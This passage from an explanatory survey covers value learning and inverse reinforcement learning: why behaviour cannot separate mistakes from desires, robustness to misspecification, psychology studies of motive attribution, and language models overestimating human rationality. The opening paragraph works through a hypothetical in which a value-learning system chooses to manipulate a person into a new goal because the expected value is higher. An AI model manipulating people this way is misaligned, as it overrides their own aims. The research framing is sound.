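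Uncertainty about motives can also lead a system to manipulate people. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can push someone into pursuing a new goal very effectively. Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 10. If the system manipulates them, the outcome is worth 9 by their old goal and 200 by the new one, and the system assigns a 1% probability to the new goal being what they really want. The expected value of manipulating them is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the system chooses manipulation.

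### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this does not work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something, and argue in three steps:

1. Every explanation that fits contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
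2. The degenerate explanations are barely longer than the policy. To write the greedy one, a programmer adds a line that gives 1 to the action Omar would take and 0 to the others, and a line that picks the action with the highest reward.
3. The explanation that people would accept is longer, because it also has to specify how far Omar's behaviour departs from what he wants, and when.

A system that prefers short explanations will then choose a degenerate one. Reversing an explanation also adds little more than two minus signs, so "he wants to miss the bus" is about as simple as "he wants to catch the bus".

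Armstrong and Mindermann proved the first two steps and the claim about reversal for programming languages that can express operations such as "take the highest" briefly. This condition matters because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the single character 0 and all the others are extremely long. Switching languages changes the length of every explanation by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. What counts as a reasonable language is an open problem.

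The third step is a conjecture supported by evidence about people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include details like these. People also disagree about what is rational. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) argued for one answer to a well-known puzzle about risky choices, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. If the policy does not settle such questions, any particular answer makes the explanation longer.

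The argument depends heavily on this conjecture. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program. If reversing the ordinary explanation adds ten bits, the ordinary one has a prior probability about 1,000 times higher. The proved result about reversal allows a gap of this size, so it does not show that a system would give a goal and its opposite similar probabilities. A simplicity prior fails badly only if the ordinary explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. That is very plausible, given how many biases people have, but nobody has proved it.

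Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate explanations still do well when running time counts as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a system could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

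### What people add

People nevertheless tell mistakes from desires every day. Omar's colleagues would all say that he overslept, and none would say that he wanted to miss the bus. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share beliefs about the reward or the planner that no amount of observed behaviour could establish. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. One example is that people do not generally do the opposite of what they want. Another is that someone who complains about a habit probably does not want it.

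In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong suggests that these assumptions come from an "empathy module" that works similarly in everyone. People also mistakenly see motives in the wind, the stars and the stock market, which he takes as evidence that the module is a product of human evolution and not of pure logic. He expects that humans and aliens would misjudge each other's motives, however much each side knew about the other.

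A commenter on the essay reasonably replies that people learn what a doorknob is from a few examples, without a special module, and could learn what "wanting" is in the same way. An alien that saw ten labelled examples of human motivation and a lot of unlabelled video of people might well form roughly the human concept, with some borderline cases. Armstrong answers that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motives are observers' interpretations of behaviour, and two very different interpretations can be equally valid.

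As the commenter points out, the proposal does not contradict the theorem. The labels contain information that the behaviour does not, so whoever writes them supplies the normative assumptions. Labelling could work well for Omar, because nearly everyone would label his case the same way, but it would work less well for a heavy gambler, because people disagree about whether the gambling is a mistake.

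*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) similarly concludes that a method must either assume how rewards lead to behaviour or learn this from data. It learns the relationship through supervised learning, which needs examples where somebody already knows the reward.

Looking inside a person's head might also help, but Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that this needs assumptions too. Alice has a full house that only four tens would beat, and she calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is unlikely to hold the two missing tens. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he does hold them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

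If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50%, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below 50%. This would settle the matter only if we knew which quantity in her brain represented the chance of winning, and we couldn't learn that from the procedure alone. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice we could learn a lot from how Alice plays other hands, but say that we would be relying on many normative assumptions to interpret them. The example proves less than the theorem because it covers a single decision, but a sensible person might believe either of its explanations.

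### What a doctor's decisions reveal

A few normative assumptions can be enough, even for someone who reasons badly. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the right answer. In their main example, a doctor in an emergency room decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the cost of not treating someone who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, then

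- treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c
- not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c)

Treating is the better choice when q is greater than c. If a doctor treats every patient whose risk is at least 10% and nobody else, c must be 0.1, so this doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

To find c, the analyst looks for the risk at which the doctor starts treating. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and Russell's formula shows that 369 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If risks near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes ten times as many. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough, because all doctors who prefer right decisions to wrong ones will act identically. Uncertainty therefore makes this kind of inference easier.

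The method can also work for a doctor who makes mistakes. Suppose the doctor is too rushed to look at anything except blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best possible use of those. The analyst can work out each patient's risk from these two measurements alone, and the doctor's decisions again follow a threshold. The analyst can find c even without knowing which measurements the doctor ignores, given a technical condition on how the doctor's possible decision rules vary with c. This requires observing many more decisions, and the number grows with the square of the precision required.

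This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell make several assumptions. They assume that the doctor prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones, which rules out the reversed explanation. They also assume that the doctor minimises expected cost and uses the best rule among those considered, and that the analyst knows the patients' true risks. If the analyst assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best ones, without specifying how they fall short, even unlimited data will not identify c.

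Kim and colleagues assume only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. They proved that a sufficiently varied group of demonstrators can narrow the possible rewards down to those that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the group comes close to behaving that way. The guarantee holds only if the limits are correct, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Two standard methods, one of which gives each demonstrator a noise level, can remain wrong by a fixed amount on data where the error of Kim and colleagues' method is arbitrarily small.

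Another possible assumption is that mistakes fade with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a system that watches someone who is still learning a task. In one of their two models of the learner, the person gradually becomes noisily rational. They proved guarantees for some methods and showed that none is possible in other cases.

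### Which wrong models are harmless

Any model of behaviour simple enough to use will be at least slightly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. The answer depends on what the model gets wrong and how the reward will be used.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers systems that only need to know the best behaviour and systems that need to rank every possible plan correctly. If a system only needs the best behaviour, it can assume noisy rationality and still find it, whatever pattern the person's mistakes follow, as long as the best action is always the most likely one and no action has zero probability. If some other action is sometimes the most likely, as when Omar presses snooze, this result is no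 longer guaranteed.

Ranking every plan is much harder. Suppose someone values tea at 3, coffee at 1 and water at 0, and picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A system that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 will infer that tea is the favourite, but it will put the values at about 1.8, 1.1 and 0. It will therefore conclude that the person prefers coffee (1.1) to a fifty-fifty chance of tea or water (0.9). In fact they would prefer the gamble, which is worth 1.5 to them. Skalse and Abate proved that, when ranking every plan, the only harmless error in the noisy choice rule is a wrong value of β, because it just scales all the rewards up or down.

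A system that assumes perfect rationality cannot safely be wrong about anything. It has to treat every lapse as something the person wanted.

### Small errors in patience and physics

None of the common models is robust to errors in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions. Skalse and Abate first proved this under the requirement that the learned reward give exactly the right best behaviour or ranking. They expected small errors to lead to similar rewards, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale where 0 means two rewards rank all plans identically, 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated, and 1 means they rank plans in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the worst-case distance between the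 learned reward and the true one is at least about 0.5.

This happens because large rewards can cancel out under one discount factor but not under another. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone can travel from start to finish directly or through a midpoint. Suppose we add 900 to the reward for the first leg of the longer route and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the second. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves as before, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.91, the longer route is now worth 10 less. If we make both changes a hundred times larger, it is worth 1,000 less, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. This is reward shaping with the wrong discount factor, and the original person's behaviour cannot reveal it.

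A system can also infer the wrong reward if it is mistaken about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate imagine someone on a slippery grid, where a step to the right leads right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for stepping right, so the person behaves the same way under either. On dry ground, where a step right always goes straight right, the first gives 1 and the second −1. A system that doesn't know the ground is slippery can therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants. Even an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and real ground can cause this error if the rewards are large enough.

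They also proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward is robust to small errors in the observed behaviour. A person who picks A over B 50.1% of the time behaves almost the same as one who picks it 49.9% of the time, but they have opposite preferences. Excluding small rewards does not help, because large rewards can cancel out and leave only a tiny preference.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards can break a guarantee. Real people may not have enormous rewards that almost exactly cancel. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible rewards can remove some of the problems. For example, if only one kind of move earns reward, the discount factor no longer affects which behaviour is best. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached more favourable conclusions by making stronger mathematical assumptions. But relying on such limits requires knowing that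 the true reward satisfies them, and errors in the discount factor are hard to avoid because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

### When preferences change with time

The results so far assume that people discount exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes them better. In one version, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t), which gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how this can make people change their minds. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30. Before joining, the whole plan has a value of −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems better than not joining. After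 joining, exercising has a value of −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home seems better.

The person's behaviour depends on whether they predict this. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person predicts that they would go home, so they never join. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned. All three want the same things and discount in the same way, so a system also needs information about which kind of person it is observing.

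Even a system that knows it is watching a naive hyperbolic discounter whose choices are noisy may still be unable to tell a mistake from a desire. Suppose it infers from the person's choices that joining beats staying out by 1, and that going home beats exercising by 1. Someone else who enjoyed owning a membership by 1, disliked exercise by 1 and got no later benefit from it would behave in exactly the same way. If an assistant tries to help each of them act consistently, with a discount factor of 0.9, exercise is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 for the original person, so going home was a mistake, but it is worth −1 for the other, who wanted to go home.

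Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment whenever the person discounts the next step differently from the exponential rule that the system will use on their behalf. This is true even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person. Skalse and Abate left open what happens if the system is also wrong about how the person discounts, although most IRL methods assume exponential discounting.

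## Psychological experiments: how people, and language models, infer others' motives

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied the assumptions people use to infer one another's motives, mostly by describing someone's behaviour to volunteers and asking what the person wanted or believed. These experiments show fairly clearly which motives people infer, but seldom whether the inferences are right, because the person described is usually invented and has no real motive to compare them with.

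### Essays written to order

The best-known error is correspondence bias, the tendency to conclude that a person's attitudes match their behaviour even when the situation alone could explain it. A system makes the same kind of mistake if it infers that Erna dislikes apples when she passed one up only to be polite.

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, along with the exam question, which told the writer to criticise Castro's Cuba, to defend it, or to do either. The students estimated what the writer really thought by predicting the writer's responses to ten statements about Castro, giving a total between 10 (strongly against) and 70 (strongly in favour). The students' own views averaged about 32 on the same scale.

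In a second experiment, with 97 students, the essay was the opening speech for a college debate, and either the debater or the team's adviser had picked the side. In a third, 121 students listened to tapes of a man with a northern or southern accent arguing for or against racial segregation. The scale for this topic ran from 15 to 105, and higher scores meant stronger opposition to segregation. The table gives the average estimates of the writer's or speaker's true attitude.

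| | Chose "for" | Chose "against" | Gap | Told "for" | Told "against" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Castro, debate speech | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |
| Segregation, northerner | 37.7 | 90.1 | 52.4 | 59.7 | 89.5 | 29.8 |
| Segregation, southerner | 28.9 | 80.8 | 51.9 | 47.9 | 73.2 | 25.3 |

In all four comparisons, the gap in the last column was roughly half the size of the gap for freely chosen sides. It would have been about zero if the students had thought that the instructions fully explained the essays, so they allowed for the instructions only partly.

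The averages don't show how much the students disagreed. In the first experiment, the variance of estimates for the writer who had to defend Castro was more than eight times that for any other writer. Apparently, some students took the essay at face value, while others almost ignored it because the exam question had dictated the writer's position.

Inattention does not explain the result, because students in the debate experiment who read an assigned pro-Castro speech recognised that the debater had little choice. They rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris also made some students write a speech to order before judging someone else's, but this did not systematically change their estimates. Other students read a balanced speech by a debater told to attack Castro. Defying an order ought to reveal more than obeying one, but they rated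 this debater's attitude to Castro at about 40, no more favourable than that of the debater who had praised Castro on instruction.

Jones and Harris acknowledged that the writers could have refused and had chosen their own arguments, so a fluent defence of Castro might be a sign of some sympathy. The researchers expected the effect to disappear if someone only read out a prepared speech under strong pressure. They concluded that people treat constrained behaviour as more informative than a rational analysis would suggest.

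*Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) lists more than a dozen experiments that replicated the effect, and quotes Jones's description of it as "a candidate for the most robust and repeatable finding in social psychology". For over 20 years, students at Carleton College in the United States have repeated a version that uses essays about school vouchers. Most people still believe that the writers favour the side the instructor assigned.

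### Competing explanations

The psychologist Lee Ross introduced the term "fundamental attribution error" in 1977. In Walker and colleagues' summary, Ross thought that observers wrongly believe character has a strong effect on behaviour and the situation a weak one. Gilbert and Malone (1995) argued that an observer may not notice the pressure on someone, may have unrealistic expectations of how people behave under it, or may misread the behaviour itself. Other psychologists proposed that people judge character automatically and then correct for the situation only with effort. This would explain why the bias gets worse when observers have something else to think about.

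These explanations suggest different remedies. Telling observers about the pressure should help those who had not noticed it, but the students in the essay experiments already knew about the instructions. They must have either underestimated how much the instructions would affect people or failed to use what they knew.

Correspondence bias is easily confused with the actor-observer asymmetry, the idea that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. A student might blame their own failed test on a barking dog that kept them awake, and a classmate's on laziness. The essay experiments did not compare how people judge themselves with how they judge others. A 2006 meta-analysis by Bertram Malle found little support for the asymmetry.

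Malle also separated two claims that had both been called the "fundamental attribution error". The first is that observers generally prefer to explain behaviour by character, which the evidence did not support. The second is that observers infer a person's lasting traits from what the person does in one situation. The evidence did not contradict this second claim, which is much closer to what the essay experiments found.

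### When the inference is reasonable

It may be reasonable to infer something about a writer's views from an essay even when the writer was told which side to take. Suppose an instructor tells 100 students to write in favour of Castro, and 30 of them support him. If everyone complies, supporters write 30% of the essays, so an essay is no evidence of its writer's view. But if all 30 supporters comply and only 49 of the 70 opponents do, supporters write 30 of the 79 essays, or 38%. A reader who knows about the instruction should then think the writer slightly more likely than the average student to support Castro.

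Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, argue that real instructions work like this. They cite a 1980 study by Sherman in which fewer than 70% of students complied when asked to write in support of a controversial school policy. Their model adds the pull of the situation, s, to the pull of the person's disposition, d, and converts the total into a probability:

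P(action) = σ(s + d)

Here σ is the same function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities in RLHF. In their example, visitors to a museum decide whether to put money in a donation jar, and the average visitor has d = 0, so has a 50% chance of donating when there is no pressure. A donation always raises the best estimate of the visitor's generosity, but raises it less when there is more pressure to donate. If nobody is watching, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.39. It rises to only 0.08 if a member of staff is standing over the jar and warning that the museum is nearly bankrupt (s = 3), and to 0.75 if the visitor has just said they must choose between donating and eating lunch (s = −3).

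The model reproduced the pattern of ratings in the first Castro experiment. Walker and colleagues assumed readers believed that about 70% of people opposed Castro and that the instruction would make a neutral person comply 88% of the time. They had to choose these figures themselves because nobody had asked the original readers what they believed, but they report that other reasonable figures give the same general pattern.

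Morris and Larrick had already collected better evidence in 1995. According to Walker and colleagues, the pair repeated the Castro experiment and also asked readers to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that an opponent of Castro would write a favourable essay if forced to. The readers' conclusions about the writer were consistent with these estimates.

Another experiment is hard to reconcile with Ross's explanation. Quattrone (1982) told people what a writer already thought about legalising marijuana, showed them the writer's essay, and asked whether something about the experiment had influenced it. People inferred outside pressure even when the writer's known opinion was enough to explain the essay. If people generally underestimated the influence of situations, they should have inferred too little pressure. The probabilistic model predicts both results, because an action is evidence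 about whichever of s and d the observer does not know.

These findings are good evidence that the readers reasoned sensibly from their beliefs, but not that those beliefs were correct. A reader who greatly overestimates how many people would refuse an instruction will infer too much from an essay, even with flawless reasoning. Jones and Harris thought it fair to assume that each of their students would have agreed to write the essay. If so, it was a mistake to infer anything from which side the writer took, though the choice of arguments might still have been informative. Nobody can settle this by checking the writers' true opinions, because the writers were fictional.

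A system can infer only the sum of pressure and desire, s + d, from a person's behaviour, much as it could infer only a combination of belief and desire in the café example. If it underestimates the pressure, it will overestimate how much the person wanted to act.

### Extreme features and bad motives

Observers also have to choose between motives when someone had several possible reasons for a choice. In seven studies with more than 2,000 participants in all, Barasz, Kim and Evangelidis (2019, *I know why you voted for Trump*) found that when a chosen option has one extreme feature, observers tend to assume that this feature mattered most to the person who chose it. The researchers call this the value-weight heuristic, because observers use a feature's value, meaning how extreme it is, to guess its weight in the decision.

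*Clinton voters inaccurately fixate on Trump's extreme positions* (Dolan, 2018) reports that Hillary Clinton's voters thought Donald Trump's immigration policy had mattered more to his voters than those voters said it had. Some people may have voted for Trump despite the policy, and an observer who assumes they voted because of it will probably misjudge what else they believe. The researchers found a similar pattern outside politics, where the more extreme people thought the weather was in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, the more likely they were to assume that somebody had moved there for the weather. According to Esade, the business school where two of the researchers worked, people made such inferences even after being told that their information was incomplete.

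Suppose someone chooses between two cities that are equally good except for their weather. The weight they give weather is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and they follow the noisy choice rule with β = 1. If the sunnier city has an advantage of 0.5, choosing it raises the probability that they have the higher weight from 50% to 57%. If the advantage is 2, the probability rises only to 53%, because nearly everyone would choose that city. Wonderful weather may well be why someone moved, but their move is weaker evidence that they care about weather more than other people do than a move for slightly better weather would be.

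An extreme policy is different, because voters disagree about whether it is good or bad. Suppose a voter is equally likely to favour a policy, oppose it or not care, with weights of 1, −1 and 0, and the candidates are otherwise equally attractive. If the winning candidate's position is stronger by 0.5, a vote for that candidate raises the probability that the voter favours the policy from 33% to 41%. If it is stronger by 2, the probability rises to 59%. Observers are therefore right to learn more from a vote for an extreme candidate. But the probability that the voter does not care stays at 33% either way, which observers could easily overlook.

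The voter study at least compares observers' inferences with what Trump's voters said about themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because some voters may have played down a reason they expected others to condemn, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. Barasz told Dolan that some people really are motivated by the extreme feature, and that the researchers do not know which ones. Barasz added, "Nor do we have data about the frequency or likelihood of the error."

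Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020), in *The worst-motive fallacy*, tested whether people assume that others act on their worst motive. In one of their stories, a politician wants to hire an unemployed engineer both to give him work and to have him send messages that trick her opponent's supporters into voting on the wrong day. The engineer refuses to send the messages. She can then either give him honest work or hire a hacker who will mislead the voters. Participants predicted her choice, said what they would choose themselves, and rated each motive from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good).

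This tests which motive people think came first. It resembles blocking the walker's path, because the two motives lead to the same action until the original plan fails.

The first experiment had 323 participants and used four stories. The worse people rated the bad motive relative to the good one, the more they expected the character to act on it. They also expected the character to behave worse than they would themselves. Walmsley and O'Madagain then preregistered and ran a larger experiment, which added eight new stories to the original four. They excluded 41% of the responses, mostly because people had failed attention checks or taken the test more than once, leaving 967.

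The main effect did not replicate across the twelve stories. It appeared again in the original four but not in the new eight. Walmsley and O'Madagain plausibly suggest that people also expect characters to act on the more extreme motive, whether good or bad. In the original stories the bad motives were more extreme, averaging 8.2 points from neutral against 7.5 for the good ones. In the new stories the bad motives were milder, averaging 5.6 against 7.4, which could have cancelled out any bias towards the worst motive.

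However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and testing it would require new stories with evenly matched motives. So far, the evidence for the worst-motive fallacy comes from four stories. In both experiments, people also expected others to act on the more extreme motive and to behave worse than they themselves would. The first of these results fits well with what Barasz and colleagues found for features of a choice.

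### Ranking 47 choices

Observers infer others' motives much better when they can see all the options and nobody is under pressure. According to *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own, and by preschool age they notice when someone picks an item more often than chance would predict.

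In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 adult students a set of 47 cards. In one version, each card showed the bags of sweets somebody could have taken and the bag they took, which always contained a particular sweet, X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. In the other version, the bags held electric shocks, and the students judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

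Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with a model of inverse decision-making, which, like IRL, infers preferences from choices. The model adds up the value of everything in a bag and assumes that people choose between bags by the noisy choice rule. In a simplified example, each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, and the probability that it is worth 2 starts at 40%. The choices below change the probability that X is worth 2.

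| Bag taken | Bags left behind | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 40% |
| A and X | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X | A; B | 56% |

The choice in the first row doesn't show whether the person wanted X, because they would have got it either way. In the second row, they might have wanted A or just more sweets. Taking X alone is better evidence that they wanted it, and the more alternatives they turned down, the better the evidence.

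The students' average ranking for sweets had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the model's, where 1 would mean the same order. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on how the model compared preferences. A model based only on how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best did very badly, with a correlation of −0.51 for sweets. It did not account for other explanations, so it counted taking the only bag available as strong evidence of a preference.

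A second experiment, with 160 participants, included a case that earlier theories could not settle. Lee takes a bag containing X and A and turns down two other bags of two sweets each. Rachel takes a bag containing only X and turns down two bags of one sweet each. Lee gave up more sweets, which suggests a stronger preference, but Rachel's choice points more clearly to X. The model predicts that Rachel probably likes X more than Lee does, and participants agreed.

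In a third experiment, 30 participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence than a single choice, as the noisy choice rule implies. This means they did not assume that others choose perfectly. If someone always took the best option, seeing them repeat a choice would reveal nothing new.

Averaging over a group can make its members look more systematic than they are. For 21 of the 39 students whose shock rankings the researchers analysed, a rule based on a single feature of the choice fitted better than the model did, and the best-fitting feature varied from student to student.

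The people on the cards were hypothetical, so these results show only that participants agreed with a model, not that they were right about real motives. The model uses the noisy choice rule, so anyone who reasons like it will also miss systematic errors. The task was also easier than judging the essays, because everything relevant was printed on the card and nobody had to guess how much pressure the chooser was under.

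### Which errors carry over to algorithms

A standard IRL algorithm can make the same mistake as people if its records leave out the situation, even though it doesn't form a quick first impression and then fail to correct it, as some psychological explanations say people do. Suppose a system has the essays about Castro but not the exam questions. It will treat every essay as freely chosen, which is the same as setting s to 0. In the first experiment, readers placed the writer of a pro-Castro essay at about 60 when the position was freely chosen and at about 44 when they knew the writer had been instructed to take it. The system would place both writers at about 60, a larger error than that of the readers who partly allowed for the instruction.

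Adding the instructions to the records would help only if the system could also learn how strongly those instructions affect people. Researchers could estimate this by observing the same people with and without an instruction, or by measuring how many people refuse it. An algorithm with this estimate could correct for pressure more consistently than a distracted person could.

The value-weight heuristic also does not transfer directly to reward models. Barasz and colleagues studied what people infer from somebody's choice, whereas a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, some of which may show that the extreme feature was not the reason for the choice. Only tests on reward models can show whether they still give extreme features too much weight.

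Human biases matter more directly when a system learns from examples of behaviour that people have labelled with motives. If the labellers tend to choose the most extreme motive, the system will learn to do so too, and collecting more labels will not remove an error that most labellers share.

The experiments do not provide an error rate to apply to algorithms. A 21-point gap on a scale of attitudes towards Castro measures how much the inferred attitude changed with the essay, not what share of inferences about real people are wrong.

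### Language models as observers

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, much of it about other people, so they could plausibly pick up people's habits of explaining each other's behaviour. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five models from 2024 on two tasks.

In the first task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems that people had already answered. They compared the models' predictions with people's choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff weighted by probability). The table shows the rank correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

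| | With the higher expected value | With people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

All five models predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than people actually do. GPT-4o's predictions of monkeys' choices were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had chosen.

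Some of the difference may come from the format of the predictions. The researchers took one answer per problem from each model that reasoned before answering, so the model predicted a single choice, as the expected-value rule does, while the human data were the proportions of people choosing each gamble. But the models showed a similar pattern when asked to predict proportions, so the format cannot explain all of the difference.

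Reasoning step by step made the models better at ranking which gambles people would prefer, even though it also made them overestimate how rational people are. When GPT-4o answered immediately, its predictions correlated less with expected value (0.28), but also less with people's choices (0.48). Without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

For the second task, Liu and colleagues gave the models the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues' experiment, two at a time, and asked which choice showed the stronger preference for X. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. For shocks, its correlation with the inverse decision-making model was much lower, at most 0.74. Where people's rankings differed from that model's, GPT-4o's tended to differ in similar ways.

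Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's expectation that others will act rationally, and do not reflect how people really act. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people predict that others' choices between gambles will be closer to expected value than their own choices are. This makes the conclusion plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not collect human predictions for their own gambles to compare with the models' predictions.

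The ranking task is weaker evidence about rationality than its high correlations suggest. Jern and colleagues found that a model that assumes people choose perfectly ranks the 47 choices almost the same way as one that assumes their choices are noisy, so they needed their third experiment. GPT-4o's ranking therefore shows that it draws similar conclusions to people, but not how rational it assumes the chooser is. Neither task put the chooser under pressure, so neither tested for correspondence bias.

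If a language model assumes people are more rational than they are when it explains their behaviour, it will tend to interpret their mistakes as desires, as IRL does when it assumes perfect rationality. For example, an assistant might infer that someone who buys a lottery ticket every week enjoys gambling, and recommend a casino, when the person only overestimates a small chance of winning.

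## Simulations in which the true motive is known

A simulated person has a known motive, unlike the invented characters in psychologists' experiments, because the researcher writes the person's reward function and bias in advance. An algorithm infers a reward function from the person's behaviour, and the researcher compares it with the true one.

### Temptation and false beliefs

The simulated people in Evans and colleagues' work can hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. They discount hyperbolically, so they may change their minds as a reward gets closer. In the main example, a naive diner sets out for a vegetarian café but passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to the starting point, so this was a poor route whichever meal the diner wanted.

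Suppose donuts are worth 6 to the diner, the café is worth 11, and the diner weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the start, the nearer donut shop is 3 steps away and the café is 6, so donuts have a weighted value of 6/4 = 1.5 and the café 11/7 ≈ 1.6. The diner heads for the café. At a junction further on, the second donut shop is one step away and the café is three, so the values are now 6/2 = 3 and 11/4 = 2.75, and the diner turns off for donuts. If the café were worth less than 10.5, the diner would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more than 12, the diner would have continued to the café. A system that allows for temptation can therefore infer that the diner values the café more, even though the diner never got there, while a system that allows only for random slips has to conclude that the diner's choices are extremely noisy.

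A sophisticated diner foresees the temptation of donuts and takes a longer route to the café. The detour also passes a closed noodle shop, so the diner may have been avoiding donuts or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was shut. Evans and colleagues' algorithm infers beliefs, biases and rewards together, so it can give each explanation a probability.

In another example, a diner chose donuts on two trips and the café on one. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split given the reported margin of 7 points. People's explanations of single trips were clearer. Those who had already seen evidence that the diner liked the café rated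 temptation as the best explanation for going to the donut shop. Those without this evidence more often mentioned a false belief or a preference for one branch over the other, and the algorithm also ranked these explanations above temptation.

Like Jern and colleagues' rankings, these comparisons show only that a model's inferences match people's, not that either are correct. Evans and colleagues said that finding an alternative to human judgement was a priority for later work.

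### Eight biases and 64 candidate rewards

Chan and colleagues compared inferred rewards with the true ones. They began with the Bellman equation, which gives the long-run value of a situation to someone who always takes the best action:

V(s) = maxₐ E[r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this equation.

| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the simulated person |
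|---|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Noisy rationality | Slips at random, less often when more is at stake |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control | Misjudges how random the outcomes are |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Size of the reward | Loss aversion | Weighs losses differently from gains |
| Adding up rewards | Neglect of duration | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
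| Discounting | Short-sightedness, first version | Uses too low a discount factor |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness, second version | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future |

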